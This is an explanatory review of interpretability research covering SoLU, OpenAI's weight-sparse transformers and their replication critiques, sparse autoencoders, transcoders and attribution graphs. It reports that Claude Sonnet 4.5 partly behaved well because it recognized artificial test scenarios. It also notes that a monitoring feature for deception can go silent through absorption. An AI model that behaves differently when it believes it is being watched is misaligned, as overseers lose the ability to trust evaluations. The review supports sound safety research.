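The paper acknowledges that SoLU might hide features, which prompted Gwern to worry that pressure for readable neurons hides the real computation. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, he argued that a model people wrongly believe they understand is more dangerous than one they know they don't. He compared the hidden computation to CycleGAN, an image-translation system that training pushes towards steganography, which means hiding information inside images that look ordinary.

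Gwern then applied the idea to the research field, where citations, funding and tenure go to researchers who produce "interpretable" models that work almost as well as ordinary ones. He suggested that some of these methods may succeed only because existing tests can't detect the uninterpretable parts that remain.

The second argument fits SoLU better than the first. Training rewarded SoLU models only for predicting text, so it did not favor neurons that misled the judges. But the team chose between designs, looking for one that performed as well as an ordinary model and had neurons that looked clear on inspection. Its only test for inspecting neurons missed weak activations. A design that moved the difficult features into weak activations would do well on both criteria.

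The forum post that quotes Gwern argues that interpretability requires tradeoffs, and it traces the problem to the demand for equal performance. If a model benefits from superposition, giving each neuron one concept must either worsen performance or leave the other concepts to be stored somewhere else. Separating all the concepts without losing performance would require a larger model, possibly an exponentially larger one if each combination of neurons can represent a different concept. The post concludes that researchers need tools for difficult cases such as polysemantic neurons, because current architectures will always produce them.

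SoLU without the extra LayerNorm suppressed features spread across neurons, but it lost performance. Adding the LayerNorm recovered the performance and seems to have recovered those features too. This is a useful example for arguing that developers should accept some performance loss for interpretability, because it suggests that refusing any loss can lead researchers to a design with hidden features. But it doesn't show that accepting the loss would have solved the problem. The blinded test covered only SoLU models with the LayerNorm, so there is no comparable evidence of how readable the version without it was.

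Elhage and colleagues accepted much of the criticism in advance. They warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood every feature, and that the hidden features might be harder to study than those in an ordinary model. They still thought SoLU was "a net win" because they understood many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer.

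SoLU's value depends on what the model is for. More readable neurons help a researcher learn what kinds of features language models contain, even if other neurons become less readable. But a safety team that wants to rule out a dangerous feature needs a complete list of features, which SoLU may have made harder to compile. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) takes the less favourable view that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm without eliminating it.

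### From architecture to dictionary learning

Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, eleven months after the SoLU paper, that it was now focusing on dictionary learning.

The team was cautious about this choice. After a series of small experiments, it believed that superposition would not have an easy solution and needed a more systematic effort. It did not know how many features to look for, or whether the ones it found were fundamental to the model or just a convenient way to describe it. It also found sparse autoencoders, which it later adopted, fragile and sensitive to their settings. The team planned a large investigation that would either find superposition in real models or provide strong evidence against the approach.

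Five months later, Bricken and colleagues explained more fully why they had abandoned architectural changes. They would have welcomed a model without superposition even if it performed too poorly to be useful in practice. But after significant work, they decided that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable". Neurons stayed polysemantic even without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. They did not expect a sparse autoencoder to have the same problem, because it learns by minimising squared error.

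Anthropic's decision to change direction is better read as evidence against making activations sparse during training and expecting every neuron to have one meaning. It would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the interpretability tax was too high, since Anthropic didn't give that as its reason and the team had been willing to accept a very high tax in a research model. Anthropic's explanation concerns sparse activations in general. It doesn't assess SoLU or discuss models in which most weights are zero.

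Bricken and colleagues also changed how the team checked its results, by looking at the full range of a feature's activations, including the weak ones. One feature from their sparse autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activated this feature, 81% were Arabic, but the share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active. The SoLU judges, who saw only the strongest activations, would have missed that difference. The most similar neuron in the same model responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher who studied only neurons would hardly have noticed that the model represented Arabic.

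### Whether any production model used SoLU

No developer appears to have announced a production model that uses SoLU. For open models, this is some evidence that none does, because developers publish the code and settings needed to run them, including the activation function. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers "uncommon".

The lack of public reports that closed models, including Anthropic's own, use SoLU is very weak evidence that they don't. Companies rarely disclose such details, and they could easily adopt an activation function that doesn't hurt performance without mentioning it. Anthropic's interpretability research on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle whether that model uses SoLU. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites the SoLU paper, but this isn't evidence that the model uses the function. The features in the study come from the vector that passes between layers,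 which researchers can analyse whichever activation function the MLPs use.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automatic method for explaining neurons on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. It called such models an ideal test-bed because SoLU pushes neurons towards having one meaning. But a method that works on SoLU models may not work on other models. *Understanding Large Language Models* lists the reliance on SoLU as a limitation of this kind of work, along with the difficulty of explaining more complex neurons in later layers.

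If no company put SoLU into a product, price can't have been the only obstacle. The version with the LayerNorm had no measurable loss in performance at 50 billion parameters, so a company could have used it without spending millions more. But its benefit at that size was also small, and within about a year the team that invented it had moved on to dictionary learning.

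## Weight-sparse transformers: OpenAI's research models with a large cost

Anthropic looked for an interpretable design that performed as well as an ordinary model. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped that requirement. They trained language models that need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models, and justified them entirely on the grounds that the models' computation is easier to follow.

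The OpenAI team wanted a model whose computation researchers could trace, which goes beyond what the judges in the SoLU study tested. If training leaves a neuron with only a few connections, a researcher can follow each one.

### How OpenAI trained the models

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that two versions of GPT-4 generated. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code.

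Training starts with a dense model. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. If a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and an update leaves them at 0.80, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.02, the last two become zero. The program still calculates updates for these zeros, so a weight can come back later, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. This may be partly why the team thinks its method explores the possible patterns of connections inefficiently.

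The team can make the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. If 10 million nonzero weights are spread across 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000, each neuron has about 100 of them instead of about 1,000.

The models also keep only about one activation in four at each point where a layer reads or writes. The team found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. The team also replaced LayerNorm, which turns zeros into other numbers by subtracting the mean, with a version that only rescales.

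The models keep one dense component, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. It adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current one. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but they are easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow each other.

### How the team isolated a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different operations are valid for each.

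They describe the model as a network of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the vector that passes between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they give each node i a gate that is open if a learned number τᵢ is positive and closed otherwise. They then train only these numbers to

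minimise task loss + c × (number of open gates),

where c sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. A closed gate fixes its node at the node's average value over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation. The same gates apply to every prompt and every token. A gate's switch from closed to open has no useful slope for training to follow, so the procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

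The target is usually a task loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The results depended heavily on the pruning settings, so the team ran 256 jobs for each combination of model and task.

### The evidence for smaller circuits

The main comparison was between a sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary text. Averaged across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss. The model could still do a task after the team ablated everything outside the circuit, so the circuit was sufficient. It was also necessary, because performance collapsed when the team ablated only the circuit.

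Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer can't assume that a change that improves performance will keep the circuits small.

The factor of 16 also depends on which units make up the circuits. If a dense model stores features in directions that don't line up with its neurons, a circuit made of neurons will look large even if the computation is simple. The size of a dense circuit also depends on the method used to find it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that ordinary models also have small circuits of neurons, and it too evaluates them with mean ablation.

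Removing weights from a model after training doesn't seem to be enough to make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on an image model. In the original dense model, the circuit for recognising one class of image contained 19.8% of the nodes on average. With 70% of the weights removed, that share rose by about 1.1 percentage points. The increase is small, and 70% is far below OpenAI's 99.9%, but OpenAI's method would lead one to expect a decrease. The difference may be that OpenAI's models are sparse during training, so they can learn computations that need few connections.

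### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Its main step uses an attention head, which compares a query calculated from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The head then copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best.

1. An early MLP layer reads the opening quotation mark. One neuron is positive for both kinds of mark, and so detects a quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
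2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The team was therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. A safety team would need to search this way to find a function nobody had thought to test for.

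Some nodes also mean the same thing outside the task. One channel is positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the training text, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team chose this example because it is unusually clean, and says other nodes are less clean.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and the model closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough.

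An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is 0.07:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | One bracket (wrong) |
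| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the complete, unpruned model. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so the prediction held without imposed sparsity. These results are some of the strongest evidence in the paper because the team used its explanation to predict a failure it had not been looking for.

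The circuit is less tidy than it looks in the drawing. The team removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and it warns that this technique can hide superposition. The six channels in the simplified account have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The team doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task. It chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

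### The compute bill

Sparse models need extra compute both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect better hardware to eliminate this overhead. In a forum post about the work, they wrote that they will probably never be able to pretrain frontier models directly with this method.

The OpenAI team thinks better engineering could reduce the extra compute these models need. Many neurons stop responding during training, which wastes compute. Even with sparse weights, calculating the weight updates still means multiplying two dense matrices, and the optimiser keeps records for every weight, including those set to zero. The long transition from dense to sparse would also take a lot of compute in a large model. The team tried some of the necessary changes early on but chose to keep its code easy to experiment with.

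Compute is one obstacle to scaling, but the team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A 2026 survey of the field by Barez and colleagues lists both problems as unsolved.

### A readable GPT-3

One of the team's alternatives is to build sparse models purely for study, with capabilities up to those of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, researchers who had mapped the sparse ones would know what to look for in a frontier model. There is a little evidence that the circuits are similar. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, and their losses on individual tokens correlate about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so the bracket result is better evidence.

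We can roughly estimate the cost of training such a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying by 100 to 1,000 gives 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. If each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training would cost about $44 million to $440 million. A modern dense model could match GPT-3 with less compute, which would lower both figures, but nobody has measured the multiplier at that size, and it could be higher.

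### Bridges to dense models

The other alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect them with bridges. At each layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The training objective has four parts:

1. The sparse model should predict text well.
2. Each bridge should reproduce the other model's activations accurately.
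3. If a dense model's early layers feed through a bridge into the sparse model's later layers, the output should match the dense model's.
4. The same should hold when sparse layers feed into dense ones.

A researcher can then find an understandable node in the sparse model, change it, and send the change across the bridge to see whether the dense model responds as expected. Gao and colleagues ran two such tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they used a double-quoted string and set a sparse channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they used code ending in "return True", which a new line should follow, and changed a channel to make the line look like the start of a loop. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

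The team picked the nodes by hand and calls these results preliminary. In two cases, a direction found in the sparse model could control a dense one, but this doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. A bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so using one brings back the worry about faithfulness that training a sparse model was supposed to avoid.

Bridging a whole frontier model would take far too much compute. The team suggests training a sparse model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception or refusal. That would take less compute, but it would explain the dense model's behavior only on that kind of text.

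### Whether the circuits are faithful

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The basic result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two language tasks, but on a third only some of them did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several further tests cast doubt on whether the circuits described what the models do.

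The first used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model should predict "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita left". The researcher instead used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit that predicted "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. The procedure found one that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The complete model doesn't behave this way, so the procedure had built a new function out of the model's parts.

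Another test compared pruned circuits with the complete model. One attention head focused on the name in the complete model, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token and got the right answer by a different method. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the complete model.

The researcher also checked how circuits behaved on new prompts. In sentences with two names, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and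 many of those found a circuit that was almost always wrong on these new prompts.

Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this in OpenAI's paper. They admit that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to still work when a researcher replaces any supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it. The nonsense task weakens that defence. Most combinations of ablated nodes may well be harmful, but the pruning procedure searches for the rare ones that help.

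In the discussion of the replication, a researcher who works on splitting weights into simpler components made the related point that, with enough nodes to choose from, someone can get almost any result by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel. The suggested remedy is to ablate random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that one convenient combination is not enough. The OpenAI team does not appear to have published a reply.

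Unlike the original, the replication set ablated nodes to zero, which usually produced smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, matching a pronoun to a name took around 100 nodes. The replication also did not test OpenAI's own circuits, and its author concludes that the pruning procedure is flawed, not that sparse training is.

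The criticism therefore affects OpenAI's 16-fold difference more than its bracket-counting explanation. The 16-fold difference comes directly from the pruning procedure and would need to be measured again with a stricter one. The bracket-counting explanation is better supported because the team tested its predictions on the complete model.

### Whether single weights have a meaning

Researchers can study what each weight does without identifying circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, the function for one weight in OpenAI's model returns true when the current token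 is "import" or "from".

To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function was false, and called the result the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040 nats. Restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.00004, so recovery is 0.90. Restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.00038, so the inverse is 0.05 and the score is 0.90. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a function that was always true would get a perfect score.

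They tested OpenAI's model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small public dense model. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen:

| Model | One new sample of text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
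| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, gives shares of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those figures match the single-sample column, so the stricter column is the better one to quote. In that column, the absolute shares are much smaller and the advantage of sparse models is much larger.

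The replication's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strict test, a nonzero weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass as one in the dense model. Some of that gap may come from how the test measures a weight's effect. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one changes the loss very little, and noise can hide the change. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

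Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but they reach that majority by counting weights that are zero as explained. Of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model, 85% failed the strict test. Some of these may have meanings that a short function about neighbouring tokens can't express. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the test doesn't depend on the disputed pruning procedure, so it provides useful independent evidence that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to describe.

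### Attempts to lower the cost

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model. They replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ A × B.

This creates intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to be most accurate on the activations the model normally produces. Applying it to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the remaining weights lowered this to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model the team trained from scratch with OpenAI's kind of sparsity. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many.

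That comparison leaves out the text that GPT-2 had already learned from. The models were also much less sparse than OpenAI's, with about 32% of their weights nonzero. The model trained from scratch may have been a weak example of its kind, because on two of four tasks, ablating its circuits barely reduced performance or improved it. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants sparse connections without a large penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty stays small when only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

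*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations when there is little training text and the model has to reuse it. This seems to contradict OpenAI's figure, but the level of sparsity in that paper was chosen to save the most computation, while OpenAI chose a level at which people can follow the connections, however inefficient it is.

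Activation sparsity may produce small circuits with less compute than weight sparsity. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed only eight active MLP neurons per layer in a five-layer model trained on children's stories, the model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model to match its loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median size was 12. These circuits are easier to find than OpenAI's because each has to work on only one prompt and the attention layers stay intact, so the sizes of the two sets can't be compared directly.

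### What OpenAI was willing to fund

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says the team hopes to scale it to larger models. OpenAI funded the research and released the models and code, and outside researchers can inspect one of the models on Neuronpedia's public *CircuitGPT-Python* page. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026 still describes scaling as a challenge, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger successor.

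OpenAI has not proposed using these inefficient models in a product. The company suggests reducing the inefficiency before deployment, either by extracting sparse circuits from dense models or by finding more efficient training methods that "might be easier to put in production". The forum post by Gao and colleagues likewise presents an interpretable GPT-3 as a scientific tool that could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition.

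So the case is good evidence that a leading laboratory will fund an interpretable architecture with no prospect of saving money, but weak evidence of what extra cost it would accept in its main model, because even a large multiple of a small model's cost can be a small sum. To use made-up figures, a model that would normally cost $1,000 to train would cost $1 million after a 1,000-fold increase. Adding 10% to a $500 million training run would cost an extra $50 million, and the developer would also pay more to serve every user.

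## Whether post hoc dictionary learning makes sparse architectures unnecessary

A developer who doesn't want to sacrifice performance for interpretability can train the most capable model available and interpret it afterwards with dictionary learning. If researchers learn as much this way as they would from a sparse architecture, the developer has no reason to use one. Dictionaries have well-documented flaws, but these are a reason to prefer sparse architectures only if sparse architectures avoid them.

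### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Let h be the vector that a language model holds for one token at one layer. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations,

z = ReLU(W h + c),

and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them,

ĥ = b + D z.

Each column of D is a direction that represents one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to minimise the average over many tokens of

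‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. The second term also makes the remaining activations too small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) controlled sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest activations. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens.

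An example with made-up directions shows how an autoencoder can separate three features that share two dimensions:

| Feature | Direction in the decoder | Weights in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Legal text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| Computer code | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

If a French contract activates the French feature at 2 and the legal-text feature at 1, h = (2.6, 0.8). The encoder gives 2 for French, 1 for legal text and −2.56 for code, the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, and the decoder rebuilds h exactly. If a program contains a French comment and activates French and code both at 1, h = (0.2, −0.6). The encoder gives 0.65 for French and 0.20 for code, and the decoder returns (0.49, −0.12), a poor copy of h. The autoencoder works well only when features that interfere with each other rarely occur together.

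### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how the model calculated it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, again using a wide hidden layer in which few units are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

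Transcoders make it easier to connect features across layers. Suppose feature i in an early layer has activation zᵢ and writes in the direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer reads with the weights eⱼ. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the early feature contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the later one. The part in brackets is the same for every input. A researcher can therefore find possible connections from the weights alone, then check which of them the model uses on a particular text.

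An attribution graph combines these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are features active at particular tokens, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to another or to the output. As with Schug's linear neurons, researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed so that the contributions can be added together.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures the importance of an edge as

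(source's contribution to target ÷ target's activation) × target's contribution to the output.

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and 3 of that comes from a feature for Dallas. If the Texas feature adds 0.8 to the score for "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.6 of that 0.8.

In 2025, Anthropic published graphs of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to later layers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

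### Why developers prefer to interpret a finished model

Dictionary learning leaves the production model unchanged, and researchers can improve the dictionary after release. It also costs little compared with a frontier model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of GPT-4's vectors, but if we assume a length of 10,000, an autoencoder with 16 million features has about 320 billion weights. Training it on 40 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²² operations. At the H100 speed and price assumed earlier for a readable GPT-3, that is about $107,000 for one layer, or $11 million for 100 layers, excluding the cost of running GPT-4 to produce the activations. The readable GPT-3, a much less capable model, was estimated to cost $44 million to $440 million. Studying how features develop during training costs more, because each saved version of the model may need its own dictionary.

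Anthropic has used dictionaries to assess a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's system card, published in September 2025, describes a search for features that became more active during training. Some were related to recognizing artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing a test. This would be hard to learn from the model's answers. OpenAI's weight-sparse models can't provide such evidence about a product because no product runs on them.

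There is also evidence that many dictionary features affect a model's output in predictable ways. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights alone to predict which token each feature makes more likely. They then removed 100 such features per layer from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, the predicted token's score changed more than when they removed a comparable feature without a clear token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most, so the results are weak evidence of what features do when they are weakly active. The judgments in Anthropic's SoLU study have the same limitation.

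### What reconstruction leaves out

In 2024 OpenAI estimated how much its autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Researchers have since developed more accurate designs.

This tenfold loss is an estimate of how much useful computation the explanation leaves out. It is not an interpretability tax like the 100- to 1,000-fold figure for weight-sparse transformers, because users still get the original GPT-4 rather than the degraded version. The gap is still serious for a safety team, because the missing part could contain whatever the team is looking for.

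Errors compound when researchers replace many layers, since each replacement receives input that earlier ones have distorted. In 2025 Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with cross-layer transcoders, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Attribution graphs avoid this problem on any one prompt by adding error nodes, which contain the difference between the original activations and the transcoders' reconstructions. The graph then leads to the original model's output, but nobody knows what the error nodes mean.

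Reconstruction error can also spoil experiments. If a researcher changes a feature's activation from z to z′ and gives the model the decoder's new output, the model receives the intended change and the copying error together. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, recommend adding only the difference to the original vector:

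h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

If z′ equals z, the model is unaffected, as it should be.

Even a clean experiment can identify the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with a vector of three entries, where the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Only the third entry explains this difference, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is zero for both inputs. Suppose a dictionary contains a direction that mixes the first two entries equally. Copying A's value along this direction into B gives (1, 1, 0), which changes the output to 1, as for A. The model therefore appears to use this direction to distinguish A from B, even though the direction doesn't include the third entry.

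### Features that split and absorb one another

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and the features they find depend on that choice. A small dictionary might have one feature for legal text, while a larger one might have separate features for contracts, court rulings and statutes. Both can reconstruct the activations well, so reconstruction alone can't show which set of features the model uses.

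Absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring, and it follows from the penalty on active features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake", with perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "snake" with both features at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "snake" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent both facts by itself at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which the S feature is active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "snake". Similarly, a feature for deception could be inactive during a dishonest negotiation because a feature for negotiations had absorbed that case. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

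Researchers can measure how often dictionaries recover the right features only in synthetic data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In one synthetic test described in the survey, with 128 true features, a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features active per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Some automated scores for readability don't help much with language models, because in several settings they were about as high for models with randomised weights as for trained ones.

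It is also unclear what share of features a short label can describe. Liu and Deng checked whether the tokens a feature promotes form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares partly reflect the test's three thresholds, each set so that half of the features in one layer would pass it. The features that failed may still be meaningful, since some may direct attention in the next layer without promoting any recognisable group of tokens.

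### Weak results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that dictionary features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's original activations. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

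Since then, autoencoders' results have depended heavily on the method they are compared with. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a test of two ways to control which language Llama 3.1 answers in. A direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, while one calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, partly because autoencoders were available for only some of them, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. In another study, the apparent advantage of autoencoder features in classifying text shrank when researchers compared them with a stronger classifier. The wording of the prompt also matters. Circuits found with autoencoders improved sentiment classification by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

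These results are a good reason not to use a dictionary when a probe is enough. But a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe for a known target and using an autoencoder where a reusable set of features could help researchers discover something new. A safety team has to do both, and discovery is harder to score on a benchmark.

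The weak results also don't show that a sparse architecture would do better. OpenAI tested its weight-sparse models on small programming tasks, not on detecting harmful requests. A linear probe works on a dense model and would be a strong competitor to both dictionary learning and sparse architectures.

### Replacing a layer with a Mixture of Decoders

Researchers can also train an interpretable replacement for a layer and leave it in the model. If the replacement is accurate enough, the developer could deploy the model with it, and the explanation would describe a layer that processes users' queries.

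Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that transcoders lose accuracy because so few units are active. With 32 active features, a transcoder's output can only be a combination of 32 fixed directions, whereas the output of an MLP in GPT-2 Small can vary in all 768 dimensions. Their replacement, the Mixture of Decoders, keeps a dense hidden layer and makes only the choice of experts sparse.

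The layer first calculates an ordinary output vector y from the dense hidden layer. Each expert is a list of scaling factors, one for each entry of y. A gate selects K experts and gives each a weight a. The layer's output is

(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) × y, entry by entry,

where c₁ and c₂ are the experts' scaling factors. Suppose y = (4, 2), c₁ = (1, 0.5), c₂ = (0, 3), and the weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined factors are (1, 2) and the output is (4, 4).

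Each expert is mathematically equivalent to a complete linear layer, but the experts share most of their parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the replacement has 21,490 experts. Storing a separate output matrix for each would take about 51 billion parameters, while the shared version needs 37.7 million for the whole layer.

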